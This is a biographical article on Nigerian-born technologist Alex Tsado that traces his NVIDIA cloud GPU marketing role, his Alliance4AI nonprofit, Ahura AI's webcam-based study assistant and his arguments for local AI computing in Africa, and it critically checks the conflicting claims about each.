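# Alex Tsado: career from NVIDIA to Alliance4AI and Udutech

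## Education and work at NVIDIA, 2008 to 2020

Alexander (Alex) Tsado is a Nigerian-born technologist who marketed NVIDIA's artificial intelligence (AI) chips to cloud companies and later worked to bring similar computing power to Africa. He co-founded Alliance4AI (the Alliance for Africa's Intelligence), a nonprofit that promotes AI built in Africa. In 2025 he launched Udutech, a company that rents AI chips to African users. Most public information about his career comes from interviews with him and from short biographies by event organisers, partners and an investor. These accounts disagree in places, especially about what he did at NVIDIA.

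### GPUs and cloud rental

NVIDIA is an American company that designs chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). An ordinary computer's main processor, the central processing unit (CPU), has a few powerful cores that handle varied tasks in quick succession, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which require a separate calculation for each of millions of pixels.

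Training an AI model follows the same pattern. A neural network, the kind of model behind most modern AI, contains a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, works out how much each number contributed to that error, and changes each one slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a GPU can do the parts of each multiplication at the same time because they don't depend on one another. AWSInsider (2017) described the V100, a data-centre chip NVIDIA released that year, as having 5,120 general cores and 640 specialised "Tensor cores". According to NVIDIA, one V100 could do the work of 100 CPUs.

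Even so, training on GPUs could take weeks. NVIDIA reported on its developer site that a team at Amazon had cut this to days by spreading the work over several rented machines. The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in about 50 minutes. People in the field call the computing power used for such work "compute".

Cloud companies rent out computers in their data centres, which customers start, use and shut down over the internet. When Amazon began renting out the V100 in October 2017, it offered machines with one, four or eight of the chips, according to Feldman (2017), in *Amazon is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*. The machines were in Virginia, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo. Jeff Barr of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, listed four ways to pay. On-demand customers pay only for the time they use. Spot customers get spare capacity at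 a discount but can lose it at short notice. Reserved customers commit to a long period for a lower rate, and dedicated-host customers get a whole physical server to themselves.

To reach thousands of developers through the cloud, NVIDIA first had to persuade a few very large cloud companies to buy its chips. Tsado joined that effort in 2016.

### From Benin City to Columbia and Kellogg

Tsado grew up in Benin City, in southern Nigeria. When he was 13, a tutor took him through three years of mathematics in four months, according to *Alexander Tsado*, Conrad Onyango's profile for the African news service bird story agency. He had ranked 23rd in a class of 50, but after returning to his public secondary school he became its top student. He later won a scholarship to Columbia University in New York, having built a radio set as part of his application. In *How I Work From Home*, a 2020 interview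 with the Nigerian technology news site Techpoint Africa, he said he "fought [his] way to a full scholarship" after hearing that Columbia was not his place.

The African Leadership Institute, which runs a fellowship for African leaders in partnership with Oxford University, lists three awards in his entry in the African Leadership Institute's *Mappable Search of Tutu Fellows*:

- CP Davis World Scholar at Columbia University, 2008
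- Goldman Sachs Academic Excellence Scholar, 2012
- Boston Consulting Group Scholar, 2015

The same entry lists a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Columbia and an MBA from Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, but no graduation years. The 2008 award probably marks the start of his time at Columbia, so a four-year degree would have ended in 2012. If he went straight from Kellogg to NVIDIA, which is likely but unconfirmed, he would have received the 2015 award during his MBA.

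*Alexander Tsado*, his author page on NVIDIA's blog, describes his background as software engineering and finance and mentions that he had worked for the investment bank Goldman Sachs. His published biographies give neither his position there nor the dates. The 2012 scholarship shows a connection with the bank around that year, but it doesn't establish when he worked there.

### Selling GPUs to the cloud companies

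Tsado told Onyango that his job at NVIDIA was to start thinking about the cloud market and to help the biggest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, understand AI. He said he had to convince them that GPUs were important. NVIDIA gave his title as senior product marketing manager for cloud AI and high-performance computing. High-performance computing is the use of very powerful machines for heavy calculation, such as seismic analysis or molecular modelling. Product marketing involves deciding how a company presents, launches and sells a product.

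He still held the job in 2020. That year, Techpoint Africa's *Alliance4ai wants to increase AI adoption levels in Africa to meet global standards* described him as leading teams that "design and launch GPUs" on the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent. In the other 2020 interview, he said that on an ordinary working day he checked that his products were on course to meet their targets and met the people who had to do the necessary work, or did it himself.

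One example of a launch is that of the V100, which Amazon was the first public cloud provider to offer, as Feldman reported. Amazon advertised up to 14 times the processing power of its previous GPU machines and released ready-made software packages that let developers run common AI tools on the chip from the start. NVIDIA and Amazon therefore had to have the hardware, software and sales claims ready at the same time. Accounts of Tsado's career name the cloud companies he worked with but not the chips or launches, so his role in this one is unknown.

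Price was a large part of the case for the cloud. Tsado told Techpoint Africa that someone who could not afford $500,000 for a high-performance GPU computer could rent one for as little as $10. He did not say for how long, but he probably meant an hour, the usual unit for cloud prices. At that rate, $500,000 would pay for 50,000 hours, or more than five and a half years of continuous use. His purchase price was high for an ordinary GPU server of the period. ServeTheHome's *Amazon AWS EC2 P3 Instances with NVIDIA Tesla V100* mentioned a rumoured price of about $150,000 in 2017 for a server with eight V100s, which would pay for about 20 months at $10 an hour. The $10 may also have covered only part of a machine, since Amazon rented out V100s one, four or eight at a time.

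These corrections narrow the gap but don't close it, at least for a start-up or researcher who trains models only occasionally. ServeTheHome made the same point about people who train infrequently. A company that uses its GPUs around the clock may do better to buy them, although it must then run them too. TechCabal's *Nigeria’s next big export isn’t oil, it’s AI computing power* puts electricity, cooling and staff at 20 to 30 percent of the cost each year. Tsado also pointed to cloud credits, donated or prepaid allowances for renting a cloud company's machines. Some accelerators, programmes that support young companies, offered access to up to $50,000 in credits. At his $10 rate, again taken as hourly, that would cover 5,000 hours, enough in his view to get a start-up going.

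### Conflicting descriptions of the job

Other descriptions of Tsado's role differ from NVIDIA's, and most are grander. Techpoint Africa called him a "technical product manager" in its article on Alliance4AI. A product manager usually decides what a product should do, while a product marketing manager decides how to bring it to customers. TechCabal, another African technology news outlet, called him "a former Nvidia executive". Launch Africa, a venture capital firm that invested in Udutech, gave the grandest description in *Expanding access to AI compute for the Next Billion*, calling him "the engineer who built NVIDIA's GPU cloud business".

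Tsado probably worked in product marketing. NVIDIA, his employer, had no evident reason to understate his post. Techpoint Africa's work-from-home interview lists him as "Product Marketing Manager, AI and HPC cloud computing", which casts doubt on the title in its other article. A speaker biography, TechCabal's *Alex Tsado*, credits him with "leading go-to-market" for cloud AI computing, which means planning how a product reaches its buyers. The reference to teams that "design" GPUs on cloud platforms probably concerns the rental products offered there, since nothing else in his record suggests that he worked on chip design.

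"Executive" usually suggests a more senior rank than he held at NVIDIA. "Engineer" fits his degree and earlier software work, but not his NVIDIA title. Launch Africa had also invested in his company and was explaining why, which is a reason to treat its wording with caution.

The African Leadership Institute, Launch Africa and a newer profile, TechCabal's *Alex Tsado*, also say, in nearly these words, that Tsado "deployed the first Nvidia AI GPUs to the largest cloud providers globally". The similar wording suggests that they drew on a shared biography rather than checking the claim independently. The cloud companies' history also complicates the claim. AIwire's *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability* reported in October 2016 that Amazon was adding NVIDIA's K80 to a cloud that already rented out older NVIDIA graphics chips, by then three years old. Microsoft was also preparing machines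 with the K80.

The claim's accuracy depends on what counts as an AI GPU. If the phrase covers any NVIDIA chip that cloud customers could use for machine learning, Amazon was offering them before Tsado arrived or very soon afterwards. If it means chips with circuits made for deep learning, such as the V100 with its Tensor cores, the first cloud launch was in 2017, well within his time at the company. Even then, Tsado was one of many people in a company-wide effort, so "built" overstates his role. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented the company's cloud plans himself at its 2017 developer conference, where, TOP500 reported, a demonstration let users send AI work to NVIDIA's own supercomputer or to GPUs at Microsoft or Amazon.

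### The $50 billion cloud business

Tsado told Onyango that the cloud business he had worked on now brings NVIDIA about $50 billion a year. The undated profile describes events of mid-2025 as recent. NVIDIA's accounts at that time did not list cloud rental separately. The closest measure is the share of its Data Center revenue that came from big cloud companies. Data Center revenue covers chips and related equipment for large computing sites.

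CIO Dive reported that these cloud companies accounted for roughly half of NVIDIA's $35.6 billion in Data Center revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. NVIDIA (2026) reported Data Center revenue of $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026, up 68 percent, which puts fiscal 2025 at about $115 billion. If their share was about the same all year, the cloud companies spent roughly $58 billion with NVIDIA in fiscal 2025. Tsado's figure was therefore reasonable for that year but low for the year in which he seems to have given it.

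By late 2026, Tsado's annual figure was far too low. NVIDIA now reports a category called Hyperscale, which took in $49 billion in a single quarter (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*). It took in $60.1 billion in the next quarter, which ended in October 2026, according to a summary of the company's filing (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*). Together, the two quarters brought in more than twice Tsado's figure for a year.

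Hyperscale is not an exact measure of cloud rental either. NVIDIA (2026) defines it to include the largest consumer internet companies as well as the public clouds, so it covers some chips that nobody rents out. It also leaves out smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, which NVIDIA counts elsewhere.

Almost all of this growth came after the period when Tsado is known to have held the job. AIwire's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2020* (2020) gives NVIDIA's total revenue as $10.92 billion for fiscal 2020, which ended in January 2020. Data Center revenue was $2.98 billion, up only 2 percent from the year before, according to a summary published with the transcript *NVIDIA Corporation Q4 FY2020 Earnings Call*, and the cloud companies' purchases were only part of that. The steep rise began in 2023 with demand for large language models, the technology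 behind chatbots, and CIO Dive notes that NVIDIA's revenue more than quadrupled within two years.

Early persuasion may still have contributed to later sales, since cloud companies that already knew NVIDIA's chips were well placed to order more when demand rose sharply. But no published figure links any of those sales to Tsado's work, and during the period when he is known to have worked on it, the business he helped to market was less than a tenth of the size he later quoted.

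## Founding Alliance4AI and its early programmes, 2019 to 2021

Tsado turned to African AI while he was still marketing GPUs at NVIDIA. He has given two main reasons: that AI could harm Black people if they had no part in building it, and that Africa had talented people who knew too little about what the technology offered them.

### Reasons for turning to African AI

In a May 2021 interview with Built in Africa, *How Alliance4AI is Using AI to Bring Prosperity to Africans Worldwide*, Tsado spoke mostly about the harm AI could do. He said he was the only African on his NVIDIA team. The company's hardware became three to five times faster every year, and organisations such as Google and the military used it to build new technology. The people building these systems were fitting them to themselves, and by his figure less than one percent of the industry was "black and brown people". He concluded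 that without their input AI would become harmful to them and "genocidal".

In *Steps to building ethical and practical AI tools*, an undated talk for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, apparently from 2023, Tsado described one way such harm comes about. If a developer trains a model on past prison records that reflect a bias towards jailing Black people, the model will repeat that bias in new cases unless the developer corrects for it. He advised anyone worried about bias to join the industry.

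This explains how a model can make unfair decisions about jobs, medical treatment or arrests, which is serious but far short of genocide. His one percent figure is also doubtful, since "brown" would normally include the many South Asian engineers in American technology companies. In the talk he gave a similar figure, 0.9 percent, for the African presence in AI, and said that estimates varied. He may have meant Africans in the interview too.

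In Techpoint Africa's 2020 article on Alliance4AI, Tsado blamed Africa's slow start on poor infrastructure, low purchasing power and, above all, a lack of awareness. He said few people in Africa knew about the accelerators that offered cloud credits, or about what others were building with that help. Rich countries had billions of dollars to invest, he said, while "what we have is the brainpower". He wanted to connect that brainpower "in the manner of a neural network" and to pass on what Africans had learned while working abroad.

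The two accounts are compatible, because more Africans building AI would address both concerns. They may differ in emphasis because they have different audiences. Techpoint Africa covers technology businesses in Nigeria, where news of credits and mentors was useful, while Built in Africa also asked him how Africans abroad could take part.

Tsado acted as a go-between before Alliance4AI existed. He told Built in Africa that at business school he made sure every conference had an African panel. At NVIDIA he offered to be the chief executive's link to Africa, and heads of large African companies began to contact him for introductions.

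### Founding date and founders

Onyango dates the founding of Alliance4AI to 2019. An article published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, supports this date. It names Alliance4AI as one of four organisations that together had reached more than 25,000 Africans in 2019. The article doesn't break down the total or define "reached", so the number shows that Alliance4AI was active that year but not how large it was.

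Tsado probably began working on African AI informally around 2017, with Alliance4AI following as a named organisation in 2019. In 2021, he said he had worked with InstaDeep, a Tunisian AI company, for four years. Around 2018, he helped it plan a six-to-nine-month programme to train computer scientists as machine-learning researchers. In the Goethe-Institut talk, he said that he and others had been working on African AI for about six years, which also suggests a start in 2017.

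Accounts of his position in it vary:

- Director, in March 2020, according to AI Expo Africa (2020), a business conference that worked with Alliance4AI.
- Adviser, a few months later, in the byline of an ITU magazine article by Tsado and Bradshaw (2020), *Africa’s AI community set to light up the AI for Good*.
- Co-founder and board chair, in June 2020, in AI Expo Africa's notice of an online panel. The same title stands beside his name in a list of that year's speakers, Qwoted's *AI for Good Global Summit 2020*.
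- Chief executive, in May 2021, according to Built in Africa.
- Executive director, in his 2025 fellowship entry at the African Leadership Institute.

An adviser or board chair doesn't usually run an organisation from day to day, so those titles would have suited someone with a full-time job at NVIDIA. The other titles suggest a larger role. The titles changed within a few months in 2020, perhaps only because the young organisation had not settled on them.

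Tsado is more accurately described as a co-founder of Alliance4AI than as its founder, since he told Techpoint Africa, "I called some friends together to found Alliance4ai". Two undated biographies credit him alone, from TechCabal and AI 4 Afrika, a group of scholars, artists and professionals to which he belongs. Both contain nearly the same sentence about why he founded it, so they count for little more than one source. TechCabal also calls him co-founder of an "Alliance for Inclusive AI", apparently a separate body, but doesn't explain what it is.

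Tsado did not tell Techpoint Africa who the friends were, and his later interviewers and biographers don't name them either. They also don't give the organisation's legal form or the country where its founders registered it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, charities and universities that works on responsible AI, lists Alliance4AI under South Africa, although Tsado lives in California. The entry is dated 5 October 2023, which may be when it was posted rather than when Alliance4AI joined.

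### Policy, education and startups

By 2021 Alliance4AI was working with governments, schools and universities, and young companies. It advised African governments on writing AI policy. In the Goethe-Institut talk, Tsado said there were five, including South Africa and Rwanda. He did not describe the advice or say which policies it had changed.

The organisation supplied curricula on building AI responsibly and set up student clubs. According to Techpoint Africa, the curricula were meant to let people teach themselves, because Africa had few AI professionals.

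Alliance4AI listed startups in a public directory, where investors and possible partners could find them. It also passed on news from bodies such as the UN and its children's agency, UNICEF, that wanted to meet or fund AI companies. In 2020 it ran "AI clinics", which put founders in touch with AI professionals around the world for advice and mentoring.

This was a lot for an organisation that, in Tsado's words, had "little funding from friends and family". He knew the usual advice to start with one thing, but said that being able to follow it was a privilege. He told Built in Africa that a new company in the West adds a brick to an existing wall, because suppliers, trained staff and customers are already there, while a founder in an emerging market has to build the wall as well. He cited Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and the noodle maker Indomie in Africa, which both run their whole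 production and supply chain. Alliance4AI had counted more than seven "levers" that develop a technology ecosystem. It chose the three it thought most important, expecting that progress on them would help others take on the rest.

The argument describes the problem reasonably well. Training students does little for a country that has no AI companies to hire them, and companies struggle without trained staff or clear rules. The argument is weaker as a plan for a small nonprofit. Alibaba and Indomie could use their sales to pay for each new part of their operations, whereas Alliance4AI had to divide a small budget among three kinds of work. Tsado also had to leave at least four levers to others, so he too relied on work that someone else would have to do.

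### Student clubs

Under the rules Tsado described in 2020, students could form an Alliance4AI club of 5 to 40 people, open it as a chapter at their school and learn AI together through practical tasks. Techpoint Africa reported that Alliance4AI had chapters in Ghana, Rwanda and Tunisia at the time, and that students at the University of Port Harcourt in Nigeria had applied to start another.

By May 2021 there were six clubs, called FutureMakers. Tsado told Built in Africa that they excited him more than anything else the organisation did. He hoped that "several years from now" more than 100 clubs across Africa and the diaspora would train 10,000 people a year, all of whom would understand African values and heritage as well as AI.

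At the club size Tsado had given a year earlier, six clubs would have had between 30 and 240 members in total. A hundred clubs of 40 would hold 4,000 people at once, so training 10,000 a year would have required bigger clubs or two to three full intakes annually. Tsado did not say how many clubs there were in the Goethe-Institut talk. He later described a smaller goal to Onyango, of up to 1,000 young "AI builders", and Onyango's profile does not mention the clubs. The last known count is six, though the number may have continued to grow.

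### The AI for Good summit

Tsado also wanted African developers to be seen abroad. ITU holds the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva each year to find uses of AI that serve the UN's development goals. Tsado said in 2021 that Alliance4AI had persuaded the summit's organisers in 2020 that the event needed African representation, and "we got to plan two panels".

Alliance4AI's original plan was a bigger one, to host an Africa Pavilion at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, due to run from 4 to 8 May 2020. AI Media Group, the South African company behind AI Expo Africa, announced on 3 March 2020 that it would create the pavilion with Alliance4AI. According to its release, *AI for Good Global Summit 2020*, the programme would include talks on African data centres and supercomputers, lessons from startups, and demonstrations of research on malaria and African languages. South Africa's communications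 minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, would also speak.

ITU, the summit's organiser, published the plan on the summit website, which confirms that it had agreed to it. The article described the pavilion as the first time Africa's AI community would be represented at the summit. Nick Bradshaw, a director of AI Media Group, said "represented more broadly" in his company's release, which allows for some African presence in earlier years.

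Then the COVID-19 pandemic forced the summit online. The version of the same article that Tsado and Bradshaw later published in ITU's magazine omitted the word "pavilion" and the line about heading to Geneva together. It referred instead to showing African work "at the summit".

South African Government's *Minister Ndabeni-Abrahams to deliver a keynote address* (2020) gives the date of one of the two panels as 18 June 2020 and its length as 90 minutes. The subject was how African countries' AI strategies differed and what they would do for economic growth. AI Expo Africa listed Tsado as a panellist, along with Bryan Talebi, his co-founder at the training company Ahura AI. A later release from the organisers, Press Portal's *ITU’s AI for Good platform to showcase how AI is advancing SDGs* (2020), confirms that ITU held the session in partnership with AI Media Group and Alliance4AI. It names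 the minister and John Kamara of the Machine Intelligence Institute of Africa among the panellists.

The second panel is harder to identify. Jackie Berry, Vukosi Marivate, S. Ama Wray and José Cossa appear consecutively in the speaker list that Qwoted copied. Marivate is a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, and the other three are members of AI 4 Afrika, as is Tsado. The four may have shared a session that Tsado helped to plan, but the list does not assign speakers to panels.

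Onyango nevertheless credits Alliance4AI with having "created the inaugural Africa Pavilion" at the summit, but gives no year. If he means 2020, the pavilion did not open in Geneva as planned, and the panels replaced it. When Tsado described that year's results in 2021, he mentioned only the panels. Alliance4AI may have created a pavilion at a later summit, but the 2020 announcements from ITU and AI Media Group could only describe plans and do not confirm one.

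### The list of African AI startups

Onyango also credits Alliance4AI with publishing the continent's first "Top 100 African AI Startups" list, again without giving a date. Alliance4AI had some kind of directory by May 2021, when Tsado told Built in Africa that it added startups to "our list so people can find them". The directory had grown to about 100 companies by the time of the Goethe-Institut talk, so the list of 100 probably dates from 2023 or earlier.

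Tsado's own descriptions suggest that the "Top 100" was a directory that grew as he found more companies, rather than a selection of the best, as the name implies. He has not explained how a company qualified. Whether it was the first such list is also unconfirmed.

The directory was meant to correct the impression that no AI was being built in Africa. Tsado told Onyango that institutions contacted Alliance4AI to say, "We didn’t know there was any AI being built in Africa." Onyango names UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, as two that took notice. Neither has confirmed the remark.

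The companies Tsado praised also supported his view that Africa's "untapped needs" could lead to products the rest of the world would want. One was WeFarm, a Kenyan startup that let farmers exchange information by text message, without the internet. He said it had more than two million users and had raised crop yields by 60 percent, though he gave no source for either number. Another was Zindi, where companies post problems and data scientists compete to solve them. Zindi had a network of more than 25,000 data scientists in 2021.

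### Community values and jobs

Tsado did not want African developers to copy the United States. He told Built in Africa that "opportunistic" uses of AI were destroying American democracy and that the country was now trying to correct course. He said developers in Africa and Latin America should avoid "opportunistic capitalist values" and think first about community, regeneration and sustainability.

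This is close to the position of AI 4 Afrika, which held a public discussion of AI and the African idea of *ubuntu*. The American Family Insurance Data Science Institute's *Equitable AI and Africa's Futures* translates *ubuntu* as "I am because we are". On this view, a person exists through relations with others, so a developer should consider how a system affects a community as well as its individual users. Africa has many traditions, and Tsado did not say how to settle disputes about what African values require. He did give practical advice in the Goethe-Institut talk, where he urged anyone building a health tool to have a doctor on the team and anyone building for agriculture to include someone who knows farming.

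These values are in some tension with his startup work. Alliance4AI helped companies attract investors, who usually expect a profit, and Tsado did not explain how a founder should resist pressure to put returns ahead of the community.

He applied the same thinking to employment, saying in 2021 that it was "not true" that AI would destroy jobs, because the decision belonged to the person who built it. He said a developer who cares only about efficiency can eliminate warehouse jobs, while another can make a tool that creates millions of jobs. He repeated the point in the Goethe-Institut talk, contrasting automating truck drivers' work with building a tool that creates jobs for thousands. He also contrasted AI that lets a doctor see 30 patients instead of three with AI that controls people on social media.

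Builders can't determine the effect on jobs through design alone, because it also depends on demand, employers and public policy. Where many sick people never see a doctor, the doctor's software would mean more treatment and might well create work for nurses and pharmacists. Where everyone already gets care, a hospital could use the same software to employ fewer doctors.

Researchers on African labour markets give these conditions similar weight. *AI, Employment and Economic Inclusion in Africa*, the South African Institute of International Affairs' summary of its May 2026 webinar, warns that rapid and unregulated adoption of outside technology could displace workers. *Harnessing the Digital Revolution for Inclusive and Quality Jobs for African Countries*, from the British policy institute Chatham House, points out that Africa's small manufacturing sector may limit job losses from automation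 in the near term, and that governments will need suitable regulation and social protection.

Tsado's own estimate of African production strengthens the objection. He told Built in Africa that Africans built less than one percent of the things they used. If that is roughly true of software, most of the builders whose choices affect African workers live elsewhere, and well-intentioned African developers can do little about the tools that employers import. Tsado would answer that Africans should therefore build more, and he set five percent as a first target. Reaching it would take years, and until then employers and the governments that Alliance4AI was advising would make most of the decisions about imported tools.

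## Ahura AI and the case for African computing power, 2020 to 2024

Tsado left NVIDIA while Alliance4AI was still young and became an executive at Ahura AI, a San Francisco company that made software for retraining workers, while keeping his role at the nonprofit. By late 2024 he was arguing that donors would get far more from installing GPUs in Africa than from renting them from American cloud companies, which had been his customers at NVIDIA.

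### Leaving NVIDIA for Ahura

According to Africa Is a Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025), Tsado left NVIDIA in 2020. His interviews are consistent with that year but don't prove it. He was still at the company when he spoke to Techpoint Africa during the pandemic, but he talked about NVIDIA mostly in the past tense in a May 2021 interview with Built in Africa. He joined in 2016, so he probably spent about four years there.

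None of these accounts quotes him on why he left. Africa Is a Country gives the date, then says that the company's AI models failed to recognise minority groups at the time. That hints at a motive, but the article does not attribute it to him.

On 5 November 2021, Ahura AI announced that it had raised US$3 million in seed funding and appointed Tsado chief operating officer (People Matters, *Ahura AI raises US$3 million in seed round*; year confirmed by Ahura AI, 2021). The investors included CP Ventures and 2.12 Ventures. Tsado was to manage the business and product development teams.

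In the release, he spoke of an "impending workforce crisis in 2030" and of saving people's jobs. A retraining tool fits his earlier argument that developers could choose to build AI that creates work. But Ahura's sales pitch relied on predicted job losses, citing an estimate credited to the McKinsey Global Institute of 800 million by 2030.

The release also lists the consulting firm Bain as a past employer, which most of his biographies omit. It gives no dates, so he may have worked there before, during or after business school.

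### Ahura's founders and its link to Alliance4AI

Ahura announced in 2021 that Tsado had "joined the company" and did not call him a founder. People Matters, reporting the same news, called him a co-founder with Bryan Talebi, the chief executive. The company's team page, *We’re On A Mission To Transform How Everyone Learns*, lists both men as founders.

The founding date is also uncertain. The company profile *Ahura AI* on Built In, an American technology jobs site, gives 2018. EdTechReview gives 2020 and names only Talebi. In his Goethe-Institut talk, apparently from 2023, Tsado said "we started this three years ago", which also points to 2020. He may have helped Talebi from that year and taken a full-time post in 2021. The two men knew of each other by June 2020, when AI Expo Africa listed them on the same panel. Talebi may instead have given him the founder's title when he joined, as young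 companies sometimes do for senior recruits.

Ahura appears to have been a separate company from Alliance4AI, although the African Leadership Institute describes it as the nonprofit's "for-profit entity". Ahura had its own chief executive and outside investors, and its team page does not mention Alliance4AI. In his talk, Tsado introduced the two organisations separately and gave different contact details for each. If Built In's date is right, Ahura is also the older of the two. Alliance4AI could still own shares in Ahura, since neither has published a list of shareholders, but Tsado is the only link on record.

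### The webcam study assistant

Ahura's main product in these years was a study assistant that ran as a Chrome extension. Tsado explained in the talk that the learner turns on the webcam and the software tracks points on their face. It looks for signs of distraction, such as closed eyes or a glance at a phone, and prompts the learner to refocus. It also tries to detect confusion so that it can suggest asking a teacher for help.

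Skim AI, a contractor on the product, built a model to predict learners' focus from the webcam and browser contents. Another model classified web pages by whether they were relevant to the study session, and others generated quizzes and study plans. After a session, learners received an analysis of their "movements, emotions, and browsing activity habits", according to Ahura AI's *Increasing Learning engagement across corporate learning use cases*. Ahura sold the system to employers for training new staff and moving existing staff into new roles.

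Tsado said people were at first very worried about the webcam. Ahura responded by analysing the video on the learner's own laptop, so it had no recordings for a hacker to steal. It promised to sell a user's data only if the user chose to, and to give the user most of the money. It also limited what employers could see, because a manager who saw a list of every page an employee visited might fire them over it. Teachers received mainly group results, such as the share of a class that stopped watching a video after two minutes.

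Local analysis protects the video, but some results must leave the laptop for others to see them on a dashboard. Employers also seem to have received more than group averages. Ahura wrote in a customer story about Spurt!, a small company in Africa, that the dashboard "highlights staff strengths and weaknesses". A manager there used it instead of meeting individually with 16 people about what they were learning. This is a form of monitoring, although Ahura says it wants to "empower, rather than monitor" people.

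Ahura had raised $5.6 million by January 2023, according to FinSMEs' *Ahura AI Raises Seed + Round; Total Funding to $5.6M* (2023). It later sold courses on generative AI. Ahura AI's *Future-Proof Your Leadership*, which dates from 2024 or later, offers a one-day class for executives and a four-week course for managers. By then Tsado was chief operations and product officer.

### The claim of faster learning

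According to Built In's profile, Ahura's assistant will help "every digital learner to learn 3-5 times faster". The African Leadership Institute repeats the range, but neither source cites a study. Ahura has not published a fair test of the claim, which would randomly assign learners to study the same material with or without the assistant and compare how long each group took to reach the same score.

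Ahura AI has published two customer stories with figures in *How Nevada Partners reimagined online education for workforce development*. Nevada Partners, a publicly funded organisation in the United States, used the software with 21 high-school students, who logged 798 hours of learning, an average of 38 each. Two of them did well enough at graphic design to get paid work. The Nevada Partners story includes no test scores or comparison group.

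At Spurt!, 15 learners logged 60 hours, or four each on average. Ahura reported that weekly study time tripled and that time spent on mentor meetings fell to a fifth. These multiples match the ends of the "3-5 times" range, perhaps by coincidence, but neither measures how fast anyone learned. People who learn faster need less time for the same material, so the rise in study time shows at most that the learners were more willing to study. Skim AI wrote that the software raised course completion and engagement but gave no figures.

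### Advisory roles

Tsado also advised Data Science Nigeria, an organisation that trains data scientists. People Matters described him as a board member in November 2021. The board was advisory, according to Data Science Nigeria's *Meet our Advisory Board* page (copyright 2022), so he probably had no formal control over the organisation.

Tsado probably joined AI 4 Afrika before November 2021, because his biography on the group's team page, *Who We Are*, does not mention Ahura. TechCabal's speaker page, which links him to the "Alliance for Inclusive AI", does not mention Ahura either. Three development consultancies, BFA Global, Caribou and MSC, launched a coalition with that name in December 2025, but nothing on the speaker page connects Tsado with the coalition.

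### The survey of Zindi users

Tsado wrote publicly about GPUs again in an article for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), published on 12 November 2024. He wrote it with Celina Lee, founder of Zindi, the competition platform for data scientists that he had praised in 2021. UNDP and the Italian government had recently started the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, whose aims included affordable computing that runs on clean energy. The week the article was published, they were meeting African business leaders in San Francisco to seek partnerships with AI companies.

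Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*, drew on data about how 11,000 Zindi users obtained computing power:

- One percent, or about 110 people, had GPUs on their own premises and could use them as much as they liked if they paid for the electricity.
- Four percent, about 440 people, paid for GPUs in the cloud, usually with credits or investors' money. Most could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for roughly two hours a day on an A100, an NVIDIA chip that the article already called old.
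- The remaining 95 percent used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that lends out GPUs with limits on their use.

Tsado and Lee wrote that a developer in a rich country could change a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African developer might wait up to six days, 288 times as long. They did not say which models or machines they meant, so the comparison is best read as an extreme case.

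The five percent figure describes only some of the people on one platform, Zindi. Malinga (2025), in *AI boom sees growing demand for Africa’s data science talent*, reported that 92,000 had registered since it opened in 2018. Tsado and Lee did not explain how they arrived at 11,000 or when they collected the data. Competition sites attract students and beginners, many of whom don't yet need their own GPU, and researchers with good equipment at a university or company may have less reason to join. Both factors would make access look worse than it is among people doing advanced work. On the other hand, the sample leaves out anyone whose internet connection is too poor to take part.

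The article's title nevertheless applied the figure to all of "Africa's AI talent", as did the University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) and Africa Is a Country, which did not mention Zindi. A shortage is still likely because GPUs are expensive relative to economic output. *Bridging the new digital divide*, an analysis by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts the price of a GPU at 75 percent of annual economic output per person in Kenya and 69 percent in Senegal.

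### Cloud credits or local GPUs

Tsado and Lee compared two ways for donors to help. They could buy discounted cloud credits and hand them out, or they could pay for tens or hundreds of GPUs in African countries and let developers use them cheaply or for free.

Cloud credits are quicker to arrange, American cloud companies are often willing to share the cost, and donors see them as a safer first investment. But Tsado and Lee wrote that African users rarely got the newest chips and often had to wait until users in the United States had finished work for the day. Some earlier programmes had given credits to people who did not use them, while the leading researchers used up theirs within months. Credits also don't help local engineers learn to install and run a group of GPUs or test new ways of powering them.

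The two authors preferred local GPUs, which they said most African AI developers also wanted. They acknowledged "significant risks" that had so far deterred donors, and presented Alliance4AI's ways of reducing the risks. Tsado was therefore recommending an approach that his own organisation was working on.

He was more specific about the difficulties in *Africa's AI moment*, a later article for the World Economic Forum written with Miller. Many African data centres had idle equipment, they wrote, because demand was uncertain and GPU time cost too much. They also mentioned expensive loans, long delivery times and too little spending on training. As an encouraging case, they cited an incubator in Tunisia that shared one NVIDIA system among eight startups, which then attracted new investment. But incubators pick promising companies, so these startups might have attracted investment anyway.

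### The $1 million comparison

To show the difference, Tsado and Lee estimated what $1 million would buy each way. The totals can be calculated from their figures for the number of startups, the daily hours and the duration.

| | Cloud credits | Local GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 10 | 15 |
| Hours a day for each | 5 | 10 |
| Years | 2 | 5 |
| Total hours | 36,500 | 273,750 |

On these figures, local GPUs provide 7.5 times as many hours as the cloud option. But the cloud option exceeds the $1 million budget, because ten startups each spending $5,000 a month for two years would spend $1.2 million. Cutting that to $1 million would raise the advantage of local GPUs to nine times.

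The cloud price has a much larger effect. The article's figure of $5,000 a month for five hours a day works out at about $33 an hour for "an Nvidia A100 GPU". Its survey figures, $1,000 a month for two hours a day, work out at only about $16 an hour. At that rate, $1 million would buy some 61,000 hours, and the advantage would fall to 4.5 times. If a startup could rent an A100 for $3.65 an hour, the two options would provide the same number of hours.

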